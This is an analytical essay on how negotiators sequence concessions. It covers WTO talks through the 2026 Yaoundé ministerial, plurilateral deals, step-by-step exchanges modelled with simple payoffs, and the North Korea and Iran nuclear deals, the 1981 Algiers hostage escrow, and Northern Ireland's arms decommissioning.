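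At Bali in December 2013, members finally used the exception in paragraph 47 and agreed on a set of smaller deals. The most valuable was the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which set rules to speed up customs procedures. India buys grain from farmers at fixed prices to build food reserves, and WTO rules count some of that spending as a subsidy and cap it. In exchange for India's agreement, members promised not to bring legal complaints against existing programmes of this kind while they negotiated a permanent solution, which they hoped to have by 2017.

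Members had given themselves until 31 July 2014 to adopt the legal text that would make trade facilitation part of the WTO treaty. India, under a newly elected government, refused to let the text through until members settled the food stockholding question. The Bali package required members to act on trade facilitation first, and India could see that the others would have little reason to hurry over stockholding once the text was adopted.

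The United States and India reached an understanding in November, and on 27 November the members adopted the trade facilitation text and, at the same time, made clear that the protection for food stocks would last until a permanent solution was in place. India obtained this stronger guarantee by delaying the agreement for four months. Its fear was well founded, because twelve years later there was still no permanent solution, and the chair of the farm talks was planning a special session on food stocks for January 2027, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026).

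The Trade Facilitation Agreement took effect in February 2017, after two thirds of the members had ratified it, and bound only the members that ratified it. It departed from the single undertaking both in how it was concluded and in how it entered into force.

Ministers took another subject out of the round at Nairobi in December 2015, when they banned farm export subsidies. Developed countries had to stop at once and developing countries within three years, with a few exceptions, according to the Brazilian government. Governments had already cut these subsidies heavily, and the ban did not cover their larger domestic farm subsidies. Ministers also recorded that they disagreed about whether to continue the Doha Round under its original mandate, but they never formally ended the round.

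### Yaoundé, March 2026

When trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in late March 2026, the Doha Round had long been dormant, and they were not obliged to settle all their business together. They adopted three modest decisions separately, including one to continue the talks on fishing subsidies, but chose to tie the larger subjects together.

Since 1998 WTO members had promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, usually renewing this moratorium for about two years at a time. Nobody has settled what the term "electronic transmissions" covers. It probably includes downloaded books and may include streamed films, according to IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*. The United States wanted to make the moratorium permanent. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, reported that the United States would approve a work plan on reforming the WTO only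 if the moratorium lasted longer than two years. Brazil blocked the longer moratorium. Diplomats told AFP it was protesting the lack of progress on agriculture (Free Malaysia Today's *Brazil’s objection pushes crunch WTO talks down to the wire* (2026)).

By the American account, the United States compromised but Brazil refused to. In Barloon (2026), *WTO General Council Meeting*, the American ambassador to the WTO called a permanent moratorium a "litmus test" of whether the organisation could still be relevant. His government had nevertheless lowered its demand to an extension until the end of 2030 and accepted new wording on help for developing countries. He said that 164 members supported this package and two, Brazil and Türkiye, did not. Türkiye objected that nobody had defined an electronic transmission.

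Brazil gave two different reasons for blocking a longer moratorium on e-commerce duties. Its foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, told the conference that agriculture had made less progress than any other sector in the WTO's 30 years. In November 2025, Brazil and several other South American countries had already said they could not imagine a good result at Yaoundé without progress on agriculture, according to D. Ravi Kanth, who reports on the WTO for the Third World Network, an advocacy group. But a Brazilian diplomat quoted in DatamarNews' *WTO talks end in deadlock after Brazil blocks deal on e-commerce duties* said that "the U.S. wanted the sky" and that two years was the prudent choice when digital trade was changing so quickly. If agriculture was the real reason, Brazil might have accepted a longer moratorium in exchange for farm reform, but if the reason was prudence, it might have refused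 any offer. Bruegel thinks frustration over agriculture is the more likely explanation.

Bruegel reports that India seemed ready to accept four years on digital duties, so it was not the obstacle there. However, India alone still opposed adding a separate agreement to the WTO's rules, which 129 members wanted in order to make foreign investment easier. It argued that the WTO first needed legal safeguards for members that stay out of such agreements.

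Delegates from Africa and other developing regions complained that the dispute over the moratorium on digital duties had taken over the conference. In Kanth (2026), *Trade*, an African participant says that the United States made the moratorium the centrepiece of the meeting, and a South American describes everything as "being linked to it". These speakers are anonymous, and the outlet is generally hostile to American trade policy, but IISD also reports that ministers could not formally adopt the reform plan without a deal on digital duties. The least developed countries, most of them African, did not get a decision that would have let them keep trade privileges for longer as they grew richer.

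Cameroon's trade minister, who chaired the conference, said then that ministers had run out of time. Six months later, his government described the problem more frankly in a paper to members, quoted in Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026). The paper said that most ministers leave after about two days, before they are supposed to make decisions. Cameroon asked members to reorder future conferences so that ministers spend their time on questions only they can settle.

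If the dots in the diagram are issues, they form a line rather than a loop, because reform depended on the moratorium and the moratorium depended on agriculture. A breakthrough on agriculture could therefore have allowed progress on the other two. But the agriculture talks were stuck for separate reasons. One minister complained to Kanth that a single member had struck out 70 per cent of an already short text, and Kanth implies that the member was the United States. If so, two governments were in a standoff, with the United States wanting Brazil's consent on digital duties and Brazil wanting US consent on agriculture.

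Neither government had much to lose if the talks failed. Barloon later pointed out that the United States already had agreements ruling out digital duties with most of its major trading partners, and Brazil had wanted only a short moratorium anyway. This may not have been a deadlock in the strict sense, because the United States acted as though it preferred no moratorium to a two-year one. The members that wanted the reform plan or the package for poor countries had worse alternatives, and they could not separate those subjects from the dispute.

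The moratorium lapsed at the end of March. Meanwhile, 66 members that account for about 70 per cent of world trade announced that they would put the Agreement on Electronic Commerce into effect among themselves, according to the chair's summary reproduced in *MC14 Reactions* (2026). The United States took part in the early talks on the agreement but did not join.

### Back in Geneva

The conference chair asked members to keep their offers open until the WTO's General Council met in Geneva on 6 and 7 May. In April, Geneva Watch (2026), a newsletter for Canadian farmers, reported that Brazil had shown willingness to reconsider. At the May meeting, Türkiye accepted the longer moratorium, to applause. Brazil did not change its position, and neither it nor India spoke on the first day, according to Kanth's May report, also headed *Trade* (2026).

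The United States then withdrew its offer. Barloon also called the draft reform plan "flawed" and said that adopting it would harm real reform, although his government had been prepared to accept it in March in exchange for the moratorium. The EU, by contrast, regretted that members had come so close to adopting the plan but failed to do so (EU, 2026). The change in the American position suggests that the United States had been withholding its consent to bargain for the moratorium and had never valued the plan much for itself.

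Talks on reform went ahead without the plan, although American linkage had denied members an agreed mandate. The council's new chair, Clare Kelly of New Zealand, appointed facilitators in June, and by October members were discussing decision-making, development, fair competition and the WTO's basic principles. The talks achieved little. "Are we stuck? Yes," said Norway's ambassador, Petter Ølberg, in Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026). Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) reports that members had produced many ideas since 2022 but had failed to narrow their differences, even over what needed reform.

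Small delegations complained in October that they could not keep up with the number of meetings, the same burden that Wolfe had described in the Doha Round. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported that the General Council made no decisions that month and that the moratorium was still lapsed. The WTO (2026), however, described a clear shift towards more substantive discussion at a session on 23 October. Four days later, Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) judged that the talks had many ideas but little prospect of agreement.

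On 30 November the director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told members that substantive negotiations had not yet resumed in any area. She asked them to use 2027 to restore momentum before the next ministerial conference, in 2028. The chair of the fisheries talks was the most optimistic, and hoped to start negotiating on a text early in 2027.

### Agreements among willing members

Trade officials call an agreement among only some members *plurilateral*. It offers an obvious way out of a circular wait, because members that are ready to act don't need the consent of the others. Barloon told the General Council in May that if negotiations had any future at the WTO, they would be plurilateral. He announced that the United States and more than a dozen other members would promise not to charge one another digital duties, and he invited the rest to join.

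Plurilateral agreements come in two legal forms. In one, participants cut their tariffs for all WTO members, which needs nobody else's permission. Outsiders benefit without giving anything, so participants usually wait until they have a critical mass. In the Uruguay Round, groups that eliminated tariffs in particular sectors accounted for more than 70 per cent of world trade in those sectors. In the other form, participants write rules that apply only among themselves. Making these rules part of WTO law requires the consent of every WTO member, including those that don't intend to join. India has used this requirement to keep the investment agreement out of WTO law, although more than three quarters of WTO members support it.

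The participants in the e-commerce agreement tried to avoid that veto through interim arrangements. Okonjo-Iweala agreed to act as depositary, the official who receives each country's ratification. By July the agreement had 67 participants, and their plan had started a long argument in the General Council, according to a Trade β Blog report, *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Pakistan objected to the use of WTO staff and institutions without the members' consent, though not to the agreement's content. India warned of a precedent with "fundamental ramifications". The United States insisted that the agreement was not a WTO agreement, and in October it argued that the director-general had no authority to act as depositary. The EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’*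 (2026).

A worry about leverage underlies the legal argument. Suppose a group of willing members wants digital trade rules, which are worth 4 to the group if one reluctant member joins and 3 if it stays out. The reluctant member would lose 1 by joining. It wants farm reform, which is worth 5 to it but would lose the group 2.

| Outcome | Willing members | Reluctant member |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |
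| Digital rules and farm reform together | 2 | 4 |
| Digital rules without the reluctant member | 3 | 0 |

If the willing members can't act alone, they will accept the package, and the total gain is 6. If they can act alone, they prefer to, so farm reform loses their support and the total gain falls to 3. The objection is therefore sound if the package was a real possibility. But if the willing members would never have agreed to farm reform, the choice was between a gain of 3 and no gain, and the smaller agreement harms the reluctant member only if the new rules put outsiders at a disadvantage.

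There is some historical evidence that separate deals weaken packages. When negotiators added services and intellectual property to the Uruguay Round, business associations in Europe and Japan gained a reason to lobby for the whole package, including its farm reforms. In the 1990s, the industries behind the agreements on telecommunications, finance and information technology got what they wanted outside a round. Wolfe suggests that the Doha Round may have suffered because these industries were no longer pressing governments to finish it. This is plausible, though the round had many other problems.

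The objection is weaker for the digital moratorium. The United States had secured most of what it wanted through other agreements before the Yaoundé talks, so Brazil gained less leverage from its veto than the length of the standoff suggests. Brazil may have more leverage over the EU, which said in July that restoring the moratorium among all members was "the only viable long-term solution" (EU, 2026).

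Developing countries are also not a single group on the losing side. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) points out that the African, Caribbean and Pacific group has nothing positive to say about plurilateral agreements, yet two thirds of its members have joined the one on investment. A government can sensibly want the benefits of one such agreement and still fear that a general move towards them would weaken its bargaining power.

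India circulated a paper in September on the safeguards it wants for plurilateral agreements. Safeguards might guarantee, for example, that countries outside an agreement can join later on fair terms and that the new rules don't reduce their existing rights. These guarantees would protect outsiders from harm but would not restore the leverage they lose when the others no longer need their consent.

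That leverage matters most in agriculture. A government that cuts its farm subsidies helps every competing exporter, including those that offered nothing in return, so a small group has little reason to cut them alone. Wolfe observed in 2008 that members had been able to negotiate agriculture only when all of them took part. Brazil could join many agreements among willing members without getting closer to the reform it asked for at Yaoundé.

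## Exchanging concessions in steps

Trade negotiators can sign everything on the same day so that nobody has to agree first, but in many disputes one party still has to carry out its concessions first. If both parties are afraid to do so, they can divide their concessions into steps and exchange them one at a time. Diplomats tried this with the nuclear programmes of North Korea and Iran, and both attempts made considerable progress before they failed.

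### Ten small exchanges

The two parties from earlier could exchange their concessions, each a loss of 2 to the giver and a gain of 5 to the receiver, over ten rounds. In each round, the first party gives up 0.2, which is worth 0.5 to the second, and the second then does the same in return. If they complete all ten rounds, each ends up 3 better off, as before, but the first party never has more than 0.2 at risk.

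The second party also has less reason to cheat. Defaulting in one round saves it 0.2 instead of 2, and if the first party responds by stopping, it loses 0.3 for every remaining round. That loss is 2.7 if it defaults in the first round and 0.3 if it defaults in the ninth.

A government that puts the chance of good faith at one in three, which is too low for the single exchange, can still expect to gain from exchanging in steps. Suppose it thinks the other side will either deliver every time or default immediately. With ten rounds, it has a one-third chance of gaining 3 and a two-thirds chance of losing 0.2, for an average gain of about 0.87. It should begin as long as it puts the chance of good faith above about 6 per cent. Immediate default is also the worst case, because a side that defaults later will already have delivered something.

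### The last round

The difficulty arises in the tenth round, when the second party has nothing left to forfeit and is better off by 0.2 if it defaults. The first party foresees this and will not make its tenth concession. The ninth round then becomes the last, so the second party will default there instead. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so two parties who both follow it never begin.

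People rarely follow this reasoning all the way through. In 1986, Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported on students who played a similar ten-round game many times. Experienced players usually cooperated until shortly before the end, but they began to defect earlier with practice.

Exchanges unravel only if both parties can foresee a last round. If they can't, the 40 per cent rule for yearly exchanges applies to the chance of another round. A concession of fixed size eventually runs out, but the parties can make each step smaller, exchanging half, then a quarter, then an eighth. By defaulting on the first step, the second party would save 1 and forfeit 1.5, and the ratio is the same at every later step. In practice, a concession can't be divided forever. A navy recalling 32 ships this way has only one left to recall after five steps.

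Dealings outside the exchange can also protect the last round. If the second party would lose at least 0.2 in trade by defaulting in round ten, it will deliver, and the parties no longer default earlier because they expect a default at the end. If the exchange were not divided, 2 units of trade would have to be at risk. The parties can get the same effect by finishing with something they both want and can only do together, such as opening embassies, provided it is worth more than 0.2 to each of them and neither can have it early.

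### Starting small

In *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), Joel Watson studied partners who are unsure of each other's intentions and can choose how much to stake in each period. The best arrangements generally start with low stakes and raise them gradually. This lets two well-meaning partners cooperate no matter how pessimistic they are at first, because a partner who intends to cheat tends to do so early, when little is at stake.

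But the stakes can't rise too quickly. Suppose the parties exchange one tenth of their concessions and then the other nine tenths all at once. A party that plans to cheat will give up 0.2 in the first step to collect a further 4.5 in the second, leaving the other party 1.5 worse off. A few small concessions are therefore weak evidence of how a government will behave when the large one is due.

Concessions may also have to be gradual for a reason unrelated to cheating. In *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games*, Compte and Jehiel (2004) modelled parties who can walk away at any time, with payoffs that depend on the offers already made. For example, a seller might ask for 100 and a buyer offer 60, with an arbitrator who will split the difference if talks fail. If the seller drops to 70, the expected ruling falls from 80 to 65, so the seller loses 15 even without a deal. Dropping to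 98 would lose only 1. Compte and Jehiel show that this effect is enough to make the parties concede gradually, even though walking away wastes part of what they could have shared.

Even when concessions are exchanged in small steps, one side has to go first. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) that the United States do so. It would announce a conciliatory move, carry it out without waiting for a Soviet promise, and invite a response. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, Osgood wanted each move to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. Later moves would carry more risk only if the Soviet Union reciprocated.

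President John F. Kennedy knew of Osgood's book. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained, and the US and Soviet governments then took a series of matching steps. According to Russia Matters, a website on US-Russian relations, they consulted informally about each initiative but did not negotiate or verify the details. By August they had signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. Osgood's method probably helped, but the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments only eight months before Kennedy's announcement, and they might have found another way to reduce tensions.

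### North Korea and "action for action"

The six-party talks began in 2003 between the United States, China, Japan, Russia and the two Koreas. On 19 September 2005 North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes. The others offered energy aid, and the United States and Japan promised to take steps towards normal relations with it. The joint statement of the Six-Party Talks (2005) set the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action".

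North Korea also wanted a light-water reactor, a type of power station less suited to making bomb material than the reactor it already had. The others agreed to discuss one "at an appropriate time". The American negotiator, Christopher Hill, said the same day that this time would come only after North Korea had eliminated its weapons and programmes and inspectors had verified it. The next day North Korea's foreign ministry replied that Washington should "not even dream" of disarmament before providing the reactor. The six governments had agreed to alternate their actions, but not on who would start or which actions would be exchanged for which.

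Hayes, von Hippel and colleagues (2005), in *Light Water Reactors at the Six Party Talks*, pointed out that the order of steps North Korea demanded, taken literally, would delay disarmament by at least five years. They thought the demand was an opening bid and suggested a compromise. Talks about the reactor would begin after North Korea had dismantled its weapons programme, which might take three months to a year. Delivery would start once inspectors had certified its compliance, probably two or three years later.

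A reactor is hard to exchange in steps because a partly built one generates no electricity, but the builder can stop at a milestone. Under an earlier agreement, from 1994, an American-led consortium had begun work on two reactors in North Korea. North Korea had to comply fully with international safeguards before the consortium would deliver the nuclear core of the plant. The Bush administration froze the project long before it reached that point.

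In February 2007 the six governments tried smaller steps. Under the Six-Party Talks' *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007), North Korea had 60 days to shut down its nuclear complex at Yongbyon and readmit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the same period the other five governments would start delivering 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil. Up to 950,000 tons more would follow as North Korea disabled the complex and declared all its nuclear programmes.

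A separate dispute delayed even this modest exchange. The United States had accused Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau that held North Korean money, of laundering illicit funds. Washington had long called this a police matter unrelated to the nuclear talks, but according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report Tuesday, February 13, 2007* (2007), Hill now promised to resolve it within 30 days. The resolution took longer, and North Korea shut Yongbyon down in July instead of April. The Arms Control Association's *NK Shuts Down Reactor; Talks Progress* reported that North Korea then received its first 50,000 tons.

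### Eight thousand fuel rods

The next agreement, the Six-Party Talks' *Second-Phase Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007), gave North Korea until 31 December to disable three facilities and hand over a "complete and correct" declaration. Disabling a facility meant damaging it enough to keep it out of operation for at least a year. Technicians finished most of the work on time but still had to remove 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor, which would take 100 days at the fastest safe rate of 80 a day.

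North Korea could respond in proportion by changing how quickly it removed the rods. Aoki (2018), in *The Domestic Politics of Implementation*, records that it slowed removal to 30 rods a day in January 2008 because a shipment of Russian oil was late. By June it was removing only 15 a day, and it returned to 30 in early July, after the United States eased some sanctions. A country with a single large concession to withhold would have had to choose between ignoring a late shipment and suspending the whole exchange.

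The American concession that North Korea most wanted, removal from the list of state sponsors of terrorism, was harder to divide into steps because a country is either on the list or off it. On 26 June 2008 North Korea delivered its declaration. President George W. Bush responded the same day by lifting one set of trade restrictions and giving Congress the required 45 days' notice that he intended to take North Korea off the list. The White House's *President Bush Discusses North Korea* (2008) presents this exchange as action for action.

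The 45 days ended on 11 August, and North Korea was still on the list. The United States now wanted it to first accept a protocol for checking the declaration. According to Crail's *Verification Dispute Stalls NK Nuclear Talks*, American officials described the 45 days as a minimum, while North Korea treated them as a deadline. On 14 August North Korea stopped disabling the reactor, and the United States called that a violation.

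North Korea had the better argument about the order. The October 2007 agreement did not mention a verification protocol, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had said publicly in June that Washington was moving verification from the third phase to the second. The draft protocol also went well beyond the declaration, with inspectors demanding full access to any site that might have had a nuclear purpose. Aoki attributes the change partly to politics in Washington. Rice and Hill were under pressure to show results, and they adopted some of their opponents' demands to keep the talks going.

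The Americans had reason to be suspicious, however. North Korea denied enriching uranium, yet American tests had found traces of highly enriched uranium on aluminium samples and documents it supplied. A promise of a "complete and correct" declaration is also worth little if nobody can check the declaration. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant. The United States was probably right to want verification early, but it should have bargained for it in 2007, before North Korea carried out its side of the deal.

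Hill went to Pyongyang in October 2008 and reached a compromise that was partly written and partly oral. The United States took North Korea off the list on 11 October, and work at the reactor resumed two days later. In November North Korea denied that it had agreed to sampling, the collection of material that would help inspectors work out how much plutonium it had made. Hill insisted that it had agreed orally. The six governments met in December to put the terms in writing but failed, and they never met in this format again.

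By then North Korea had completed 8 of 11 disablement steps and received about 60 per cent of the oil, according to the Arms Control Association's *Six-Party Talks Stall Over Sampling*. North Korea often complained that it was ahead of the other parties. But counting steps is a poor way to measure value, because the unfinished ones included removing the fuel rods, which mattered more than most of the others.

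Having five governments on the other side made the exchange more fragile in some ways and sturdier in others. Japan refused to supply its 200,000 tons of oil until North Korea had accounted for Japanese citizens its agents had abducted decades earlier, and no one else was obliged to make up the difference. But when the United States announced in December that oil shipments would stop, China and Russia continued theirs, so North Korea kept removing rods. In April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned it for launching a long-range rocket, North Korea left the talks and expelled the inspectors. It then began extracting plutonium for weapons from the spent fuel it had removed as a step towards disarmament.

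### A single day for both sides

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal left less to interpretation. Iran made the deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, and the European Union coordinated the talks. One annex deals only with the order in which the parties carry out their commitments. The stages below come from *Annex V* and the dates from *Nuclear Agreement*, both published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

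| Stage | Date | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Finalisation Day | 14 July 2015 | The governments endorse the deal and send it to the UN Security Council |
| Adoption Day | 18 October 2015 | The EU and the United States prepare the legal acts that will lift sanctions; Iran prepares its nuclear measures |
| Implementation Day | 16 January 2016 | The IAEA confirms Iran's measures, and the main nuclear sanctions end |
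| Transition Day | Due October 2023 | The EU ends more sanctions; Iran seeks to ratify stricter inspections |
| Termination Day | Due October 2025 | The Security Council closes the case |

Implementation Day had no fixed date. In October 2015 the EU adopted a regulation ending its economic sanctions, and the United States issued waivers, but neither would take effect until the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the nuclear steps it had agreed to. The IAEA did so on 16 January 2016, and the relief began the same day.

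Iran still took the physical steps first. Davenport's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21* reports that by then it had cut the centrifuges at its main enrichment plant from over 16,000 to 5,060, reduced its enriched uranium to less than 300 kilograms and filled the core of its reactor at Arak with concrete. But the legal texts granting sanctions relief had already been signed and needed only a technical finding from the IAEA to come into force. North Korea, by contrast, had to wait for another political decision from Bush after it delivered its declaration. The June 2026 memorandum on the Strait of Hormuz had no equivalent to the IAEA's finding.

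### What each side could take back

On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal, complaining that it did nothing about Iran's missiles or regional influence. International inspectors had consistently reported that Iran was complying, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Decision to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement*.

The United States could reverse its concession almost at will. American law let the president waive many of the sanctions for only a few months at a time, so each renewal was another chance to end the relief. By November 2018, the United States had reimposed all the sanctions it had lifted.

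Iran's steps varied more in how easily it could reverse them. It could not recover the reactor core it had filled with concrete, although the head of its atomic agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, said in 2019 that it had secretly bought spare tubes. It had sent most of its enriched uranium abroad and would have to make more to replace it. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) recorded that Iran's surplus centrifuges were intact and in storage under seal.

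In the ten-round example, suppose the first party can't undo its steps, while the second can cancel all of its own at any time and recover the 0.2 it lost on each.

| Round in which the second party defaults | Saved if it can withhold only the current step | Saved if it can also cancel earlier steps | Forfeited in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
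| 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 |

If the second party can cancel all the concessions it has made, it gains by defaulting from the seventh round onwards, even if it is sure the rest of the exchange would go well. By the tenth round, the temptation to default is 2, as large as if the parties had never divided the exchange. The parties can reduce this danger by pairing reversible steps with each other and leaving irreversible steps until late.

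The example fits the events of 2018 only loosely. Trump thought the deal was a bad one and expected pressure to produce a better one, so he was not simply keeping Iran's concessions without giving anything in return. Iran had also received benefits that Washington could not take back, including more than two years of easier oil sales and access to money frozen abroad.

For about a year Iran kept to the limits anyway. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that in 2018 Iran stayed below the cap on heavy water and did not restore the Arak reactor's original design. From the summer of 2019 Iran exceeded the limits one at a time. *The Step-by-Step Unravelling of the Iran Nuclear Deal* (Mairson, 2019) traces this sequence from the American withdrawal. Iran was now using small steps to apply pressure, and each breach left part of the deal for the Europeans to save if they found a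 way to restore Iran's trade.

Much of what Iran did was technically easy to undo. The Arms Control Association's *Restoring the JCPOA’s Nuclear Limits* explains that Iran could stop enriching above the limit and dilute the excess uranium or ship it out, and that monitoring equipment would let the IAEA confirm the halt quickly. But Iran could not undo what its engineers had learned from running advanced centrifuges.

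*What Is the Iran Nuclear Deal?* notes that when Joe Biden became president in 2021, the United States and Iran both said they wanted to return to the deal but disagreed on who should act first. Iran wanted the United States to lift sanctions first because the United States had been the first to leave. Biden wanted Iran to return to the deal's limits first. Iran also asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again, which Biden had no power to give. Years of talks ended without agreement.

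The Western governments had also deliberately made the lifting of UN sanctions reversible. If any of them reported that Iran was in serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, and Britain, France or the United States could veto that vote. This made it safer for them to lift the sanctions in 2016. It also made the relief less valuable to Iran, because companies had to plan for the sanctions possibly returning. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

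### Trouble between the steps

Every interval between steps gives opponents of a deal time to act. In April 2008 details of North Korea's help with a Syrian reactor reached the press while an American team was in Pyongyang working on the declaration. Aoki reports that supporters strongly suspected opponents in Washington of trying to wreck the talks. In April 2021, five days after talks on restoring the Iran deal began in Vienna, an explosion cut the power at Iran's main enrichment plant. Iran blamed Israel and announced within days that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, far closer to weapons grade than before.

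Parties can choose to keep to a deal despite provocations that fall outside its terms. Iran tested ballistic missiles in October and November 2015, and the United States imposed sanctions on eleven people and companies over Iran's missile programme the day after Implementation Day. Both governments protested, but neither suspended its nuclear commitments. This was easier because the negotiators had left missile tests out of the deal, an omission Trump later gave as a reason for withdrawing from it.

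More steps create more intervals in which someone outside the exchange could wreck it. Suppose the chance of that is 5 per cent in each interval. Ten rounds have nine intervals, so the chance of reaching the last round is about 63 per cent. With three rounds it is about 90 per cent, but the first party then has 0.67 at risk each time instead of 0.2. Two governments should therefore prefer many small steps if they mainly distrust each other, and fewer steps, completed quickly, if they have more to fear from opponents of the deal.

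Long intervals also expose a deal to changes of government. The timetable for Iran ran for ten years from Adoption Day, a period that included three American presidential elections.

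## Mediators, escrow and outside verification

Governments that exchange concessions in steps still have to trust each other to complete each step. A third party can reduce the risk of default by holding what one side owes until the other has delivered, or by certifying that a side has kept its promise. It can also help governments reach an agreement by drafting a text that neither side has to defend as its own.

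### Frozen assets and 52 hostages

In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and President Jimmy Carter froze Iran's assets in American banks. A year later the outline of a deal was clear, but neither government wanted to deliver first. Iran refused to negotiate directly, so Algeria carried messages between them.

Algeria declared what the United States and Iran had each promised, and each government sent Algeria a statement accepting the terms. They never signed a joint text. Carter's statement, reproduced by The American Presidency Project (1981), became binding only when Iran had made an equivalent one and Algeria had received both, so neither government had to commit itself before the other.

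The exchange had four steps, according to the Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) and the agreements attached to it:

1. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York moved Iranian gold, securities and deposits to the Bank of England, into accounts in the name of Algeria's central bank.
2. Once the accounts held $7.955 billion, about $0.94 billion of it in gold, Algeria's central bank notified both governments, and Iran had to let the hostages leave immediately.
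3. Algeria's government certified in writing that all 52 had safely left Iran.
4. Algeria's central bank told the Bank of England to pay out the money.

Iran received only about $2.87 billion of this at once. Another $3.667 billion went back to New York to repay loans from groups of banks, and $1.418 billion stayed in escrow to cover other bank debts and disputed sums.

Either government could withdraw on 72 hours' notice until Algeria certified that the hostages had left, and the money would then return to the United States. But if the United States gave notice and the hostages left within the 72 hours, Iran would still be paid. Without that rule, the United States could have waited until the hostages were on their way to the airport and then cancelled.

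The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986) gives 20 January 1981 as the date of the transfer to London. The hostages flew out the same day, minutes after Ronald Reagan succeeded Carter. Iran did not have to rely on a new president to send the money. Even if Reagan had given notice at once, Iran would have had three days to complete the exchange.

Iran had less protection once it had no hostages left to withhold, because the United States still had to hand over Iranian deposits held in banks on American soil, which could take six months or more. If there was a dispute, Iran could only take it to a new arbitration tribunal in The Hague, whose awards could be enforced by courts in any country. American claimants were safer because half of each transfer from those banks went into a security account until it held $1 billion, and Iran had to top it up if it fell below $500 million. The Dutch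 central bank agreed to provide the account, according to Overheid.nl (1981), the Dutch government's online collection of laws and treaties.

Escrow still requires trust, but in the escrow agent instead of the opponent. If the first mover in the earlier example deposits its concession with an agent that might lose it, the 40 per cent threshold applies to the agent's reliability, not the other side's. Washington and Tehran could each rate the other's chance of acting in good faith well below 40 per cent while rating Algeria's well above it.

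A later exchange shows why an escrow agent's independence matters. In September 2023, Iran released five Americans after $6 billion of its money had moved from South Korea to restricted accounts in Qatar. The next month, after Hamas attacked Israel, American officials said Qatar had agreed not to let Iran draw on the money for the time being.

### Weapons and power-sharing in Northern Ireland

The Irish Republican Army (IRA), which had fought for a united Ireland, declared a ceasefire in August 1994. Its political ally, Sinn Féin, expected to join talks on Northern Ireland's future. In March 1995 Britain's Northern Ireland Secretary, Sir Patrick Mayhew, said the IRA would first have to dispose of some weapons, which was called decommissioning.

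Unionists, who wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, feared that the IRA would threaten violence whenever the talks went against it. They saw early disarmament as the best proof that the ceasefire was permanent. Republicans saw the demand as a new precondition meant to delay talks, and many thought handing over weapons would look like surrender. The International Body on Arms Decommissioning (1996), chaired by former American senator George Mitchell, heard both arguments and found reasonable concerns in each. Some of the people it met said there would have been no ceasefires if Britain had made this demand beforehand.

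Mitchell and his two colleagues concluded that the paramilitary groups would not disarm before talks, whether or not they should. One side wanted some disarmament before talks and the other wanted none until after a settlement, so the three suggested that the parties consider some during the talks, verified by an independent commission. To avoid any appearance of surrender, the groups could destroy their own weapons, and the police could not run forensic tests on them.

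The British government accepted the report, but the prime minister, John Major, also proposed elections as another way into talks, which republicans took as a rejection of the report. Major called the paramilitaries' weapons the biggest single obstacle to confidence, according to an Irish government copy of his speech (Department of Foreign Affairs, *Mitchell Report, Statement to Parliament*, 1996). On 9 February the IRA ended its ceasefire with a bomb in London that killed two people. The IRA had probably been preparing the attack since before the report appeared, so Major's response can't be the whole explanation.

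A new British government dropped the precondition in 1997. The IRA renewed its ceasefire, Sinn Féin joined the talks, and the two governments set up the independent commission under John de Chastelain, a Canadian general who had worked with Mitchell. The plan in The Irish Times' *Both governments to back Mitchell Report* was for such a commission to observe, monitor and certify disarmament.

The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 created a government in which unionists and nationalists would share power. It also committed the parties to use their influence to bring about full disarmament within two years. But it did not specify whether disarmament had to begin before Sinn Féin took its seats in government, so the dispute shifted from the order of discussion to the order in which the parties would carry out their commitments.

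David Trimble, who led the largest unionist party, insisted on "no guns, no government". Sinn Féin replied that its seats came from its voters and did not depend on what the IRA did. Sinn Féin had the better reading of the agreement, which did not require the IRA to start disarming before Sinn Féin entered government. But unionists could fairly doubt that a two-year target for disarmament meant much if the IRA would not start.

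In late 1999 Mitchell persuaded Trimble to go first. The new government took office on 2 December, and the IRA appointed a representative to deal with de Chastelain's commission. Trimble had promised his party that it could reconsider in February. On 31 January the commission reported that it had received no weapons, and on 11 February Britain suspended the government to prevent Trimble from resigning. Unionists thought they had moved first and got nothing, while republicans thought Trimble had imposed a deadline that the IRA had never accepted.

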